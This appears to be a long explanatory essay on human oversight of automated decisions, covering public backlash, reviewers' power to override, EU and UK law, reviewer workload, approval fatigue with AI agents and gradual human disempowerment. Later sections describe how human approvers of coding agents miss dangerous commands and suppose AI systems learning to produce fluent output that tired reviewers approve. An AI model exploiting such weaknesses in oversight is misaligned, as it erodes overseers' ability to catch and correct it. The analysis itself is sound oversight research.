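A company could also pay drivers $50 while charging passengers $20 and cover the difference itself. That would attract the extra drivers without pricing anyone out, at a cost of $4,500 for 150 rides. But 150 of the 300 people would still be waiting, so the company would need another way to decide who goes first.

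### How people judge uses of AI

Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Perspectives on AI*, studied which uses of AI people find acceptable and how they reason about them. Of 197 people recruited online, about half judged five AI systems that would do a person's job, and the rest judged five that would give health or diet advice. Participants said whether each system should be developed, why, and what would change their minds.

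Approval averaged about 84 percent for the personal tools and 59 percent for the professional ones. About 83 percent approved of an AI technical support specialist, 52 percent of an AI lawyer and 38 percent of an AI elementary school teacher.

Most participants reasoned about costs and benefits, but some gave a rule, such as that teaching children requires a human being. Such rules appeared in 30 percent of the answers about the AI teacher and 22 percent of those about the AI lawyer, the two systems with the least support. Greater accuracy might persuade someone who objects that an AI lawyer would make mistakes, but it would not persuade someone who thinks the job belongs to a person.

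Acceptance also varied between groups. Men were more favorable than women and other participants, as were frequent users of generative AI compared with people who used it less. People who reported frequent discrimination were less willing to see the professional systems developed. An organization that consults only its most enthusiastic users will therefore probably overestimate how acceptable its software is.

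The survey is small, and a language model sorted the written answers, although the researchers checked the sorting against 100 answers that people had labeled. More importantly, participants judged short descriptions of imaginary systems. Boston's consultation had a similar weakness, because many parents presumably did not object to a fairer timetable until they saw their own child's start time.

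### Is outrage a good moral filter?

One could argue that organizations should treat public anger as a warning that a decision may be morally wrong. The people affected know things that designers don't, such as how a 7:15 start fits with two other children's buses. They also have a strong reason to speak up and, unlike employees, don't have to worry about contradicting a manager. Within days of seeing the results, Boston's parents and Britain's students found serious problems that months of official work had failed to prevent.

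Public outcry works best as a warning when a decision does obvious harm to people who can find one another. Suppose one timetable costs 300 families $5,000 each in childcare, while another costs 100,000 taxpayers $30 each. The second costs twice as much in total, but only the first will bring a crowd to a public meeting. This difference in reaction isn't always a mistake, since losing $5,000 can ruin a family and losing $30 rarely does. But it means that few people defended the $15 million Boston could have saved, because nobody could name the children who would have benefited.

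Anger also does little to protect people whom the public dislikes. A young defendant whose age raises his risk score can't count on 8,000 people to sign a petition for him. If he is treated leniently and reoffends, people will probably protest the leniency.

Sometimes the public overrules the person it claims to protect. Roth describes a Frenchman with dwarfism who made a living by letting people throw him for sport. When some towns banned the practice as an affront to human dignity, he complained to the UN Human Rights Committee that there was no other work for him and that dignity consisted in having a job. The committee sided with France. The ban may have been right even though he clearly didn't want its protection, since the spectacle could encourage contempt for other people with dwarfism.

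Another problem is that people notice losing what they already have. If Boston had always used the MIT timetable and officials had proposed replacing it with the one the city actually had, many parents would have protested about losing good start times, and the NAACP would have had a strong complaint about race. If the public would reject whichever timetable was new, its anger is partly a reaction to change. Change does disrupt the lives of people who have arranged their jobs around school hours, but giving that disruption too much weight protects whoever did well under the old arrangement.

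### A right to be heard

Defenders of the protesters can accept all of this and still say that officials were right to back down, because people who have to live under a rule should have a say in it even if their input doesn't improve it. Some of Boston's critics objected mainly for this reason. In the Boston Teachers Union's *BPS Start Time Process Showed Little Respect for Parents, Students*, parents and students asked for respect and complained that officials had "resorted to an MIT algorithm" without enough openness.

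This is a good reason to consult people earlier and to pause when they object, but a weaker reason to let the protesters decide. Boston's school committee had voted for the policy after 17 community meetings, so the schedule also had some claim to legitimacy. The families who were happy about later high school starts deserved a say too, and far fewer of them came to the meeting. And no amount of consultation could entitle voters to underpay former prisoners.

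A superintendent who thinks a timetable is right can still have a moral reason to withdraw it if families had no fair chance to shape it.

Joichi Ito, a professor at MIT, thought people would have agreed the new schedule was better overall if they had understood its goals. The research on taboo trade-offs gives some reason to doubt this, since an explanation would also have shown parents how much sleep their children would lose so the district could save money on buses. The Regulatory Review suggests letting families try out early versions of a model and see how each change would affect other people. A parent who asked for an 8:30 start could then see which school would have to open at 7:15.

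## When a reviewer can in practice say no

Boston's parents could fight the timetable without risking their jobs. A clerk who reviews software's recommendations for a living has a supervisor and a queue of other cases, so she may have a right to override that she can't really use. To use it, she needs:

- information about the case that doesn't come from the software
- enough time to consider it
- competence, including a grasp of what the software counts and what it ignores
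- authority to change the outcome
- protection from punishment if she does

A reviewer can lack any one of these and still have the others. A Virginia judge has plenty of authority, but if she doesn't know that youth raises the risk score, she can't allow for it.

### Poland's three profiles

In 2014 Polish job centers began using software to sort unemployed people into three profiles. A clerk asked each person questions, such as what made it hard for them to find work, and typed in the answers. The profile determined what help the job center could offer. People in the third profile, whom the software rated as furthest from finding a job, qualified for very little.

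A clerk could change a profile that she thought didn't fit. According to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, clerks did so in 0.58 percent of cases, or about one in 170. The reasons they gave for leaving profiles alone were lack of time, fear of trouble with supervisors and a belief that the computer was objective. The low rate alone doesn't prove there was a problem, but the first two reasons are unrelated to whether the profiles were right.

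The clerks did have independent information, because they met each person face to face, but their authority was narrower than it looked. Suppose the software puts Marta, who has been out of work for six years, in the third profile. Her clerk agrees that Marta is unlikely to find a job soon, but thinks this is a reason to offer her training, not to refuse it. The clerk can change Marta's profile but not what people in that profile may receive. She can therefore correct a factual error, but can act on her moral objection only by giving Marta a profile that the clerk herself believes is wrong.

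Poland abandoned the profiling in 2019. Its Constitutional Tribunal had ruled in 2018 that parliament, not a minister, had to decide what data job centers could collect for it. This corrected the rule itself, but the correction came from a dispute about who may make the rules, and the clerks' rare overrides seem to have had little to do with it.

### Changing the answers instead of the result

Marta's clerk could still get her the training by making her answers look better. The sociologists Karolina Sztandar-Sztanderska and Marianna Zieleńska, who studied the Polish job centers, found that some staff adjusted answers to get the profile they wanted. The loan officers who reran applications until they passed the cut-off also adjusted the answers, but they did it for their bonuses.

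This helps Marta, but it has drawbacks that an open override doesn't. The 0.58 percent figure leaves such cases out, and officials get no hint that the rule is too harsh. The false answers also make Marta look more employable on paper than she is. If she stays unemployed, anyone who uses the records to improve the tool will conclude that people with those answers do worse than they really do. And her training depends on having a clerk who is willing to falsify a form. A clerk like Dev could do the same for members of his church, and it would be very hard to catch.

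It seems a bit unfair to blame only the clerks for this. If they have to explain an open override to a supervisor but can change an answer with one keystroke, some will change the answer. A job center that wanted to know what its staff thought could add an option for "the profile is right but the result is wrong" and make it no harder to use than the questionnaire.

### A 1 percent limit on disagreement

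UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, is a clearer case of punishment. It runs private plans for older people under Medicare, the public insurance program. One of its subsidiaries used an algorithm called nH Predict to estimate how many days a patient would need in a rehabilitation center after, for example, a broken hip. In November 2023 the health news site STAT reported that managers had told employees to keep patients' stays within 1 percent of the predicted length or risk losing their jobs. The earlier target was 3 percent.

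Suppose a case manager has 50 patients with predicted stays of 20 days each, or 1,000 days in total. If the target applies to her total, she has ten days to spare. Two patients who each need five extra days use up all ten, and she can give a third patient more time only by sending someone else home early.

A limit like this blocks both factual and moral overrides. One patient may be healing more slowly than the algorithm predicted. Another may be as well on day 20 as predicted, but live alone up three flights of stairs. The case manager may send both of them home despite knowing this from talking to them and having the time and training to act on it.

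UnitedHealth replied that it used the tool only as a guide, not to make coverage decisions. Patients' families sued, and in February 2025 a federal judge let their claims for breach of contract go ahead. Medicare's administrators have told insurers that they may use an algorithm to predict a stay but may not end someone's care on the prediction alone. That rule protects patients on paper but does much less for the case manager, whose employer can still judge her by her averages.

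Punishment doesn't have to be this explicit to work. Suppose a reviewer expects 10 units of trouble if she overrides a recommendation and the case goes badly, but only 2 if she follows it and the case goes badly, because she can then point to the software. If *q* is her confidence that overriding is right, overriding is the safer choice for her when

(1 − *q*) × 10 < *q* × 2,

which works out to *q* > 0.83. A reviewer who is 75 percent sure that the recommendation is wrong will follow it anyway if she only cares about staying out of trouble.

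### The moral crumple zone

Following the software can also be risky for the reviewer. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when a highly automated system fails, people tend to blame the nearest human operator, even if that person had little control over what happened. She calls the operator a moral crumple zone because they protect the system by absorbing the blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

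One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. When a light in the control room went out, the operators thought the valve had closed, but it meant only that the control system had sent the signal to close it. The operators did make mistakes, and early accounts concentrated on them, but they were relying on the plant's own indicator, which was misleading.

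A later case is closer to the reviewer's situation. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian in Arizona. The Parliament Magazine reports that the car had been driving itself for almost 20 minutes and alerted its human operator 0.2 seconds before the collision. Prosecutors charged the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, but not the company. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

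Investigators found that Vasquez had been looking at her phone, so she was partly to blame. That makes her case a better test of Elish's idea than one with an innocent operator. Uber had given one person the job of watching a car that almost never required her to intervene. People are bad at that job, so her inattention was also a predictable result of how the company had set up the work.

Elish's argument appears to conflict with the evidence that judges use recommendations to shield themselves from blame. I think both can be true, depending on who has more power to shape the account of what happened. An elected judge can say publicly that she followed the state's own tool, while a contractor who clicked "approve" 300 times that day will probably be told that the final decision was hers.

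Increasing the blame on reviewers can sometimes help. In the example with invented numbers, raising the penalty for following a bad recommendation from 2 to 10 would lower the reviewer's threshold from 83 percent to 50, so she would act on her best judgment. But this works only if she can tell good recommendations from bad ones. If she can't, the extra penalty shifts blame onto her without improving any decisions.

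### Wanting to look independent

People care what others think of them even when no penalty is involved. Almog (2025), in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, had 220 Americans sort 50 blurred images into categories such as "bear" or "oven". They chose an answer, saw an AI's recommendation and could then switch to it. Their bonus depended only on whether their final answer was right in one randomly chosen round.

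Every participant had to join a short video call at the end of the study to hear whether they had won the bonus. Half knew in advance that the caller would also review how often they had switched to the AI's answer, compared with other participants. They switched 4.5 percentage points less often, a drop of about a tenth, and their accuracy fell by 2.7 points. They gave up some of their chance of a bonus to avoid looking dependent on the AI in front of a stranger they would never meet again.

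These overrides were for neither factual nor moral reasons. The stakes were low, and concern about image probably matters more among colleagues, where it could lead to either more or fewer overrides. Almog's participants seem to have been embarrassed to rely on the machine, whereas the Polish clerks worried about contradicting it. An office that shows managers each reviewer's override rate should therefore expect the rate to move toward what managers seem to favor.

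Override rates are an unreliable check on whether reviewers are independent. Hennis (2026), in *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp*, advises companies that a reviewer should depart from the system's proposals often enough to show that she can. A rate of zero over thousands of cases is suspicious, but reviewers who know that someone is counting their overrides can produce an acceptable rate by rejecting a few recommendations at random.

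### Decisions based "solely" on automated processing

Whether European law restricts an automated decision depends partly on whether a human reviewer was really involved. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by law or based on the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

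Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, but a company can't escape it just by paying someone to press "confirm". In guidelines quoted in *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), the EU's data protection authorities say that an organization can't avoid the article "by fabricating human involvement". They expect the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision.

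In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The case concerned a German woman who wanted to know more about her score from SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau, after a lender turned her down. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal almost every time.

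A prediction can legally count as a decision when people nearly always act on it, even if it includes no recommendation. How often people follow it is therefore relevant evidence, but the court didn't say how often is enough. It would be odd if a credit bureau fell under Article 22 merely because its scores were so good that sensible lenders rarely disagreed with them.

The court had already addressed what a reviewer can find out, in a 2022 case about airline passenger records, which police search by computer for possible terrorists and serious criminals. It required a person to review each match individually. It also ruled out self-learning systems that change their own criteria without human involvement, partly because a reviewer may be unable to find out why such a system flagged someone. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together? Human oversight as means to achieve fairness*,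 read this ruling and the SCHUFA ruling as linking human intervention to fairness.

### Uber's drivers

Uber's treatment of its drivers has produced the most direct rulings on what counts as review. Its software flagged some drivers for suspected fraud, and the company then closed their accounts. When several drivers sued in Amsterdam, Uber said that a specialist team had examined each case. A district court accepted this in 2021. In April 2023 the court of appeal decided that the team's involvement was not much more than symbolic, partly because Uber hadn't shown what knowledge and qualifications the team had.

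Two courts could disagree because the review team existed and did something. To find out whether it exercised judgment, a court has to know what the reviewers saw, what they understood and whether they ever reached a different conclusion from the algorithm's. The company holds nearly all of that evidence, so it matters a lot which side has the burden of proof.

In a second, simpler dispute, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 in August 2026 for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022, after complaints from 171 French drivers. Some had lost access temporarily because of suspected fraud, and others temporarily or permanently because of low customer ratings. According to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French regulator that worked on the case, the Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" in these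 decisions. EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* adds that the violations have stopped and that Uber has appealed. According to Hennis, Uber says that people are now involved and that drivers can challenge a deactivation.

The fine is huge, but other companies can learn less about review from it than from the 2023 judgment. It shows only that a company needs a reviewer, not how good the reviewer has to be.

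### The AI Act and the duty to build in an override

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively, rather than giving the affected person a right. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias and stop the system. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output "in any particular situation". The article doesn't limit this to factually wrong outputs, so it leaves room for moral overrides. Article 26 requires organizations using these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

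The EU's rules for high-risk AI do not yet apply to the cases that matter most here. They were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2, 2027, for systems used in areas such as hiring, credit, welfare and policing. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, the date is August 2, 2028.

Corrêa and colleagues think the Act only partly supports the fairness that people expect from human oversight, because it divides the work awkwardly between the companies that make a system and the organizations that use it, and gives those organizations too little guidance on how to arrange oversight. It also sets no rules on how long a person should do this work, even though someone who reviews risk scores attentively in the morning may be approving everything by late afternoon.

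The Act also doesn't explicitly protect a reviewer from her employer. Another EU law, the Platform Work Directive of 2024, does, but only at companies such as Uber that organize work through an app. These companies must give the people who oversee automated decisions the authority to override them, and can't dismiss or discipline those people for doing so. The directive also requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. Member states had until December 2, 2026, to write the directive into national law. A similar rule for American insurers would make it very hard to enforce a 1 percent target like the one STAT described.

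### Britain's new rules

The UK kept Article 22 after leaving the EU but has now replaced it. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* defines a decision as solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement". This wording is clearer than the EU's, but Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes a move from a general ban with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system, in effect since February 5, 2026, that relies on safeguards. For most decisions that don't rely on especially sensitive data, a British company may now decide without a human reviewer as long as it informs people, lets them respond and offers human intervention to those who contest the result.

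Many employers don't seem to realize which kind of decision they are making. For *Meaningful human involvement*, the UK's data protection regulator (the ICO) asked employers about their recruitment software. Most said the software only supported their managers' decisions, but the ICO often found otherwise. In its example, the software marks each candidate red, amber or green, and the manager can see all of their answers. She reads the green candidates' answers carefully, reads some of the amber candidates' answers, and glances at the red candidates' answers before rejecting them.

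The ICO would say that the green candidates got meaningful human involvement and the red ones didn't, although the same manager used the same screen on the same afternoon. This seems right, and it shows a weakness in judging a process by its design. The manager had the information, authority and training to override the software, but she focused on the candidates marked green, so the people most in need of an override were the least likely to get one. The ICO also cites a survey of 1,000 UK recruitment professionals in which 37 percent said they had automated rejections entirely.

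Employers can fix this by reviewing every candidate properly or by admitting that the rejections are automated and applying the safeguards. The ICO published draft guidance on March 31, 2026, but its *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming in mid-November. The new law also lets a minister declare by regulation whether a given type of review counts as meaningful, so a minister could rule out rubber-stamping or approve it.

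Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights wrote in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (September 2026) that the "mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough" (quoted in Crick, *Human rights in the loop*, 2026). The committee wants reviewers to be informed and independent enough to form a view that the system's output hasn't shaped. Crick, a British government science adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that reviewers also need permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available.

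The committee's standard may be impossible to meet if the reviewer sees the output first. The résumé experiments suggest that even people who think poorly of a recommendation shift their decisions toward it. An office could have reviewers write down their own decision before seeing the software's, as Almog's participants did, but that would remove the labor savings that offices usually buy the software for.

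Rijo (2026) reports in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI* that the committee also asked for a dedicated AI law and for official approval of high-risk systems before anyone uses them. The government's reply was due on November 14. It had not appeared by December 1, according to Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026).

### Green's case against human-oversight rules

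Ben Green, who studies public policy and technology at the University of Michigan, thinks that most laws of this kind make things worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green reviewed 41 policies that prescribe some form of human oversight. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. The policies rely on people to catch an algorithm's errors and injustices.
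2. The evidence suggests that people can't do this reliably, even with explanations and training.
3. Officials nevertheless point to the human reviewer when they defend a controversial algorithm.
4. So the policies make flawed algorithms easier to adopt without making them less flawed, and let agencies and vendors shift responsibility to the reviewer.

The third step makes this more than a complaint about weak safeguards. A smoke alarm that works half the time is better than none, unless the landlord uses it as a reason not to fix the wiring. If a legislature approved a risk score only because a human would review it, and the review changes little, the reviewer's main effect has been to get the score approved.

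Green would require an agency to show, before using an algorithm, that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision and that the proposed form of human oversight works in practice. The public would then review this evidence, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. Much of the oversight would move from the individual clerk to institutions that can refuse the whole system. This would suit a case like Marta's, where the clerk could do nothing about the rule.

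The second step of the argument is the easiest to attack. Most people in the experiments did poorly, but some bail judges beat the algorithm, and the Colorado teams made better choices when they could see a risk score. Those teams had information that the tool lacked and no default to follow. Oversight can probably work under decent conditions, so the sensible response to bad oversight may be to improve it.

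Supporters of testing and Green may want much the same thing. In a Parliament Magazine article written while the AI Act was still a proposal, a researcher proposed randomized trials for every high-risk system, to find out whether its human overseers use good advice and reject bad advice. If they can't prevent a system's biases, the researcher argued, nobody should use it in that form. The researcher's own experiment found that people didn't learn to disregard poor recommendations even after an explanation and several rounds of practice. The EDPS (2025), the EU's data protection supervisor, likewise defines meaningful oversight as involvement that improves the quality of decisions, which an agency can't confirm without measuring something.

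People still disagree about what to do while the evidence is missing. Green's rule would keep the old way of deciding in place until the agency has proved its case, and the old way may be worse. Decisions by Allegheny County's workers showed a racial gap before they had a tool, and nobody had required them to prove that their unaided judgment was fair. A small county may also be unable to pay for a trial. It seems more reasonable to hold the present system and its replacement to the same standard, and to allow limited trials when the harm is reversible, as it is for a wrongly delayed training course but not for a year in jail.

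Moral overrides are harder to test than factual ones, because no later event shows that the reviewer was right. One way to test them is to plant cases. Airport security agencies insert images of fake weapons into X-ray pictures to check whether screeners are paying attention. A welfare office could slip invented files like that of Tomas, the kidney donor, into reviewers' caseloads, after agreeing that it would be wrong to carry out the recommendation in each.

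Such a test would need many planted cases. If reviewers catch 15 out of 20, their true rate could plausibly be from 53 to 89 percent. If they catch 150 out of 200, the range narrows to about 69 to 80 percent. The planted cases would also cover only exceptions that somebody had already thought of and that most people accept, leaving out the questions of blame, need and mercy on which reasonable reviewers disagree.

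Such tests would, however, reveal things that accuracy figures can't. The office could compare reviewers who have ten minutes per file with those who have two, or check whether the results change after managers start criticizing reviewers for high override rates. It should repeat the test whenever it cuts staff or changes targets, because a trial with well-rested volunteers is weak evidence of how the same office will perform a year later with half the people.

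## Whether human correction can keep pace with automation

Even a reviewer with good information, real authority and a sympathetic manager has only eight hours a day. An office can double its software's output by buying more computing power, but its reviewers can usually work faster only by reviewing worse. How much this matters depends mostly on the number of cases and whether anyone can tell in advance which ones to read.

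### Ten reviewers and 10,000 cases

Suppose a welfare office's software makes 10,000 recommendations a day, and 1 percent of them are objectionable, meaning wrong to carry out even though the software has the facts right. That makes 100 cases like Tomas's every day. The office has ten reviewers, who each work eight hours a day.

At six minutes per case, the reviewers get through 800 cases and recognize 80 percent of the objectionable ones. If they pick cases at random, about eight of the 800 are objectionable, and they catch about six. If they try to review every case, they have 29 seconds for each. If they then recognize only 20 percent of the objectionable recommendations, they catch 20, but with a false alarm rate of 2 percent they also override 198 recommendations that were fine.

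A filter could pick the 800 cases for them. If it gets 60 of the 100 objectionable cases into the pile, careful review catches 48. The table assumes the same 2 percent false alarm rate throughout:

| Method | Cases read | Time per case | Objectionable cases caught | Sound recommendations overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 800 | 6 minutes | 6 of 100 | 16 |
| Everything | 10,000 | 29 seconds | 20 of 100 | 198 |
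| Filtered cases | 800 | 6 minutes | 48 of 100 | 15 |

These rates are invented, but random sampling would do badly with almost any realistic rates, because the number of catches depends on how many cases people read:

caught = cases read × share objectionable × detection rate = 800 × 0.01 × 0.8 ≈ 6.

The total number of cases doesn't appear in this formula. If the office grows to 100,000 recommendations a day with the same ten reviewers, they still catch about six, but now out of 1,000. The number they miss rises from 94 to 994. If they reviewed every case, they would have less than three seconds for each.

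The filter also helps less. If it flags the same share of cases as before, it flags 8,000, of which 600 are objectionable, and the reviewers have time to check a tenth of the 8,000. They catch 48 of the 1,000 objectionable cases. Even with a perfect filter, which sent them only objectionable cases, they would catch at most 640.

The office could hire more people. It would need 125 reviewers to read all of the original 10,000 cases carefully. At $30 an hour, each case would cost $3 to review. That is very little compared with the $1,200 the bank earns on a loan like Dana's, but it is probably more than a website earns from a comment it is considering deleting. So when an organization says that people can't keep up, it sometimes means that it doesn't want to pay for enough reviewers.

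### Seconds per decision

In 2023 the news organization ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, had rejected more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022. Software picked out tests and treatments that didn't match the patient's diagnosis, and the doctors signed the denials in batches, reportedly spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to about 100 hours in total, compared with 30,000 hours if they had spent six minutes on each request.

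Cigna called the reporting misleading and said nobody went without care, because the patients had already been treated. But those patients could still get the bill. Nobody can open a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, so any medical judgment behind these denials must have gone into the list of matching diagnoses. The doctors might have done more good by spending their 100 hours checking that list.

In April 2024, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 published accounts from Israeli intelligence officers who said they had relied on a program called Lavender early in the Gaza war. Lavender rated how likely a person was to belong to a militant group. The officers said they often spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorizing a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man, although they knew the program was wrong about 10 percent of the time. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify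 terrorists and said that its analysts had to examine each target independently.

If the officers' account is accurate, checking a target's sex could catch one kind of factual error but no moral errors. A strike on a real militant may still be wrong because his children are asleep in the next room. The reported review times for air strikes and insurance claims differ by only 19 seconds, even though an insurer can later pay a claim it wrongly denied and nobody can reverse an air strike.

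### Approving what an agent does

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that carries out a task in many steps instead of giving a single answer. The person who assigns the task often also reviews the agent's work. Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, used to ask by default for permission before running a command or changing a file. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, these requests led to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

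Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission requests. Most requests are presumably harmless, so a high approval rate proves little by itself. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the company replaced one request partway through each tester's session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

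An automated check, which blocks commands it judges dangerous, stopped 937 of the same 1,053 commands, including 800 that a person had approved. People blocked only six that the check had let through, so using both would have stopped 943.

Anthropic had an interest in this result, since it was about to make the automated check the default. The testers were working in a test environment, not on projects they cared about. The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how often the testers or the software would have blocked harmless ones. But these limitations don't easily explain the drop over the course of a session, and a reviewer who has stopped reading can't object on factual or moral grounds.

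The same users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code proposes before it starts work. Many of those rejections are probably about design preferences. Still, people seem much more willing to disagree about what the agent should do than about whether it may run the next command.

Agents are also taking on longer tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, written for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) measure a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, and the horizon on METR's largely software tasks was doubling about every 3.6 months, or increasing tenfold in a year.

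If checking work takes a tenth as long as doing it, a reviewer can check 80 one-hour tasks in an eight-hour day, but only about three 27-hour tasks. If she spends just six minutes on each of the longer tasks, she can check only about one hour's worth of the work and may miss a morally important choice in the rest.

The trend is more certain than the exact figures. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time moved by less than 10 percent under every variation of the analysis, but that errors in the human completion times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR acknowledges in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work and that agents do worse on messier ones. A benefits case with a missing form and an angry landlord is messy, which is a reason to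 expect automation of such work to come later than the software figures suggest and to make more mistakes.

### Losing attention and skill

Objectionable cases are hard to spot partly because they are rare. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues had people search cluttered images for a target, much as baggage screeners do. People missed 7 percent of the targets when half of the images contained one, but 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did. The ten reviewers' 80 percent detection rate may therefore be too high for a random sample, in which 99 cases out of 100 are fine.

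People can also fail to notice that a tool has stopped working. Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop is not a control*, describes an experiment published in npj Digital Medicine in November 2026 as "Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics". Forty-eight physicians classified heart sounds with help from an AI. The AI's accuracy fell in steps from 90 percent to 60, then 50, then zero, and the physicians' accuracy fell from about 81 percent to about 58. One in eight volunteered that the system had got worse, and only 37.5 percent said so when the researchers asked them directly.

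The physicians' 58 percent accuracy is slightly better than it sounds, because the AI was always wrong and a physician who always followed it would have scored zero. They must have overridden it in most cases. Evidently they could reject one answer after another without concluding that the AI was broken. That may be good enough for correcting individual cases, but nobody will fix the tool until someone concludes that it is broken.

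Requiring physicians to form their own view before seeing the AI's answer, a popular remedy for automation bias, did not appear to help. In the final stage, the physicians who had to do this were 52 percent accurate, compared with 65 percent for those who saw the AI's answer first. Neely points out that this was a laboratory task involving a single skill, that 38 percent of the participants were still in training, and that real systems rarely fail so abruptly. With 48 participants, the true gap could also easily be smaller than the measured one. Even so, an office that plans to rely on this remedy should test it first.

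Unlike attention, skill may not recover after a night's sleep. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish clinics that had introduced an AI to help doctors find polyps during colonoscopies. They looked only at procedures done without the AI. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 percent of patients before the AI was introduced and in 22.4 percent afterward. The patients in the two periods may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't adjust for, but the doctors were experienced, and the change took only months.

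Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, combine these worries in the phrase "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that automation leaves operators with only the hardest interventions while taking away the practice that would prepare them. Reviewers of AI agents have to follow long streams of plans and actions, get tired, and approve things they haven't understood. Over the years they also forget how to do the work themselves.

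Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop. Developers often train AI systems on people's approval. If tired reviewers approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim, the systems learn to produce more of it, and the next reviewer becomes less careful. This is more a prediction than a finding, but developers could test it by comparing what reviewers approve early and late in the day.

People may not adapt to overseeing agents as they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues argue that a search engine returns pages for someone to evaluate, whereas an agent asks for permission to act while its plan is already under way. Some people have adapted by reviewing fewer of an agent's actions. Anthropic found that 62 percent of Claude Code's users had at some point switched off permission checks or told the program not to ask again about a type of command.

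Nearly all of this evidence concerns factual or technical judgment. The philosopher Shannon Vallor has argued that moral skill also depends on practice and that automation can erode it, a loss she calls moral deskilling. This is plausible, since a clerk who has decided thousands of ordinary benefit cases knows the usual excuses and so notices that a kidney donation is different. A successor who sees only the cases the software sends might miss the difference. But nobody seems to have measured this effect, and the Allegheny workers who started after the tool was introduced did not do noticeably worse than their senior colleagues.

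### When nobody is left to refuse

A clerk's power to refuse an order can restrain an institution, in addition to correcting individual cases. Suppose a minister orders the welfare office to stop payments to a town that voted against him. A hundred clerks would have to process the order, and each has a 2 percent chance of refusing and calling a journalist. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87 percent. If software does the work and ten people supervise it, the chance falls to 18 percent, even if each supervisor is as likely to refuse and call a journalist as each clerk was.

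*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues, much more generally, that economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well partly because they need people in order to function. Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army. Officials apply the law with some discretion, and soldiers and police can refuse orders. If AI does this work instead, a government needs the cooperation of fewer people and has less reason to treat its citizens well, even if it still holds elections.

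Human oversight can erode without anyone planning it. According to Kulveit and colleagues, a company that keeps strict human oversight will lose business to one that doesn't, and governments will automate for fear of falling behind their rivals. Losses of human influence in the economy and in politics also reinforce each other, because companies that need fewer workers can use their wealth to lobby against rules that would protect workers. In the worst case, Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose their influence over these systems permanently, which could lead to human extinction.

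During the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, members of the elite Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed. But refusal works only if enough people join in. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. A court-martial sent him to prison, and the army went in without him.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that such scenarios leave out resistance. Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that worsens the problem but hardly any that would slow it, although people have often organized against technologies that threatened them. Boston's parents and Britain's students are small examples. Jedlička expects major social conflict long before people lose their influence, partly because they will react to what they think is coming.

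This is a good reason to doubt that the process would be smooth or go unnoticed, but a weaker reason to expect that people would win. Protests in Boston and Britain worked because officials needed the protesters' votes and cooperation, and the worry is that officials will need them less.

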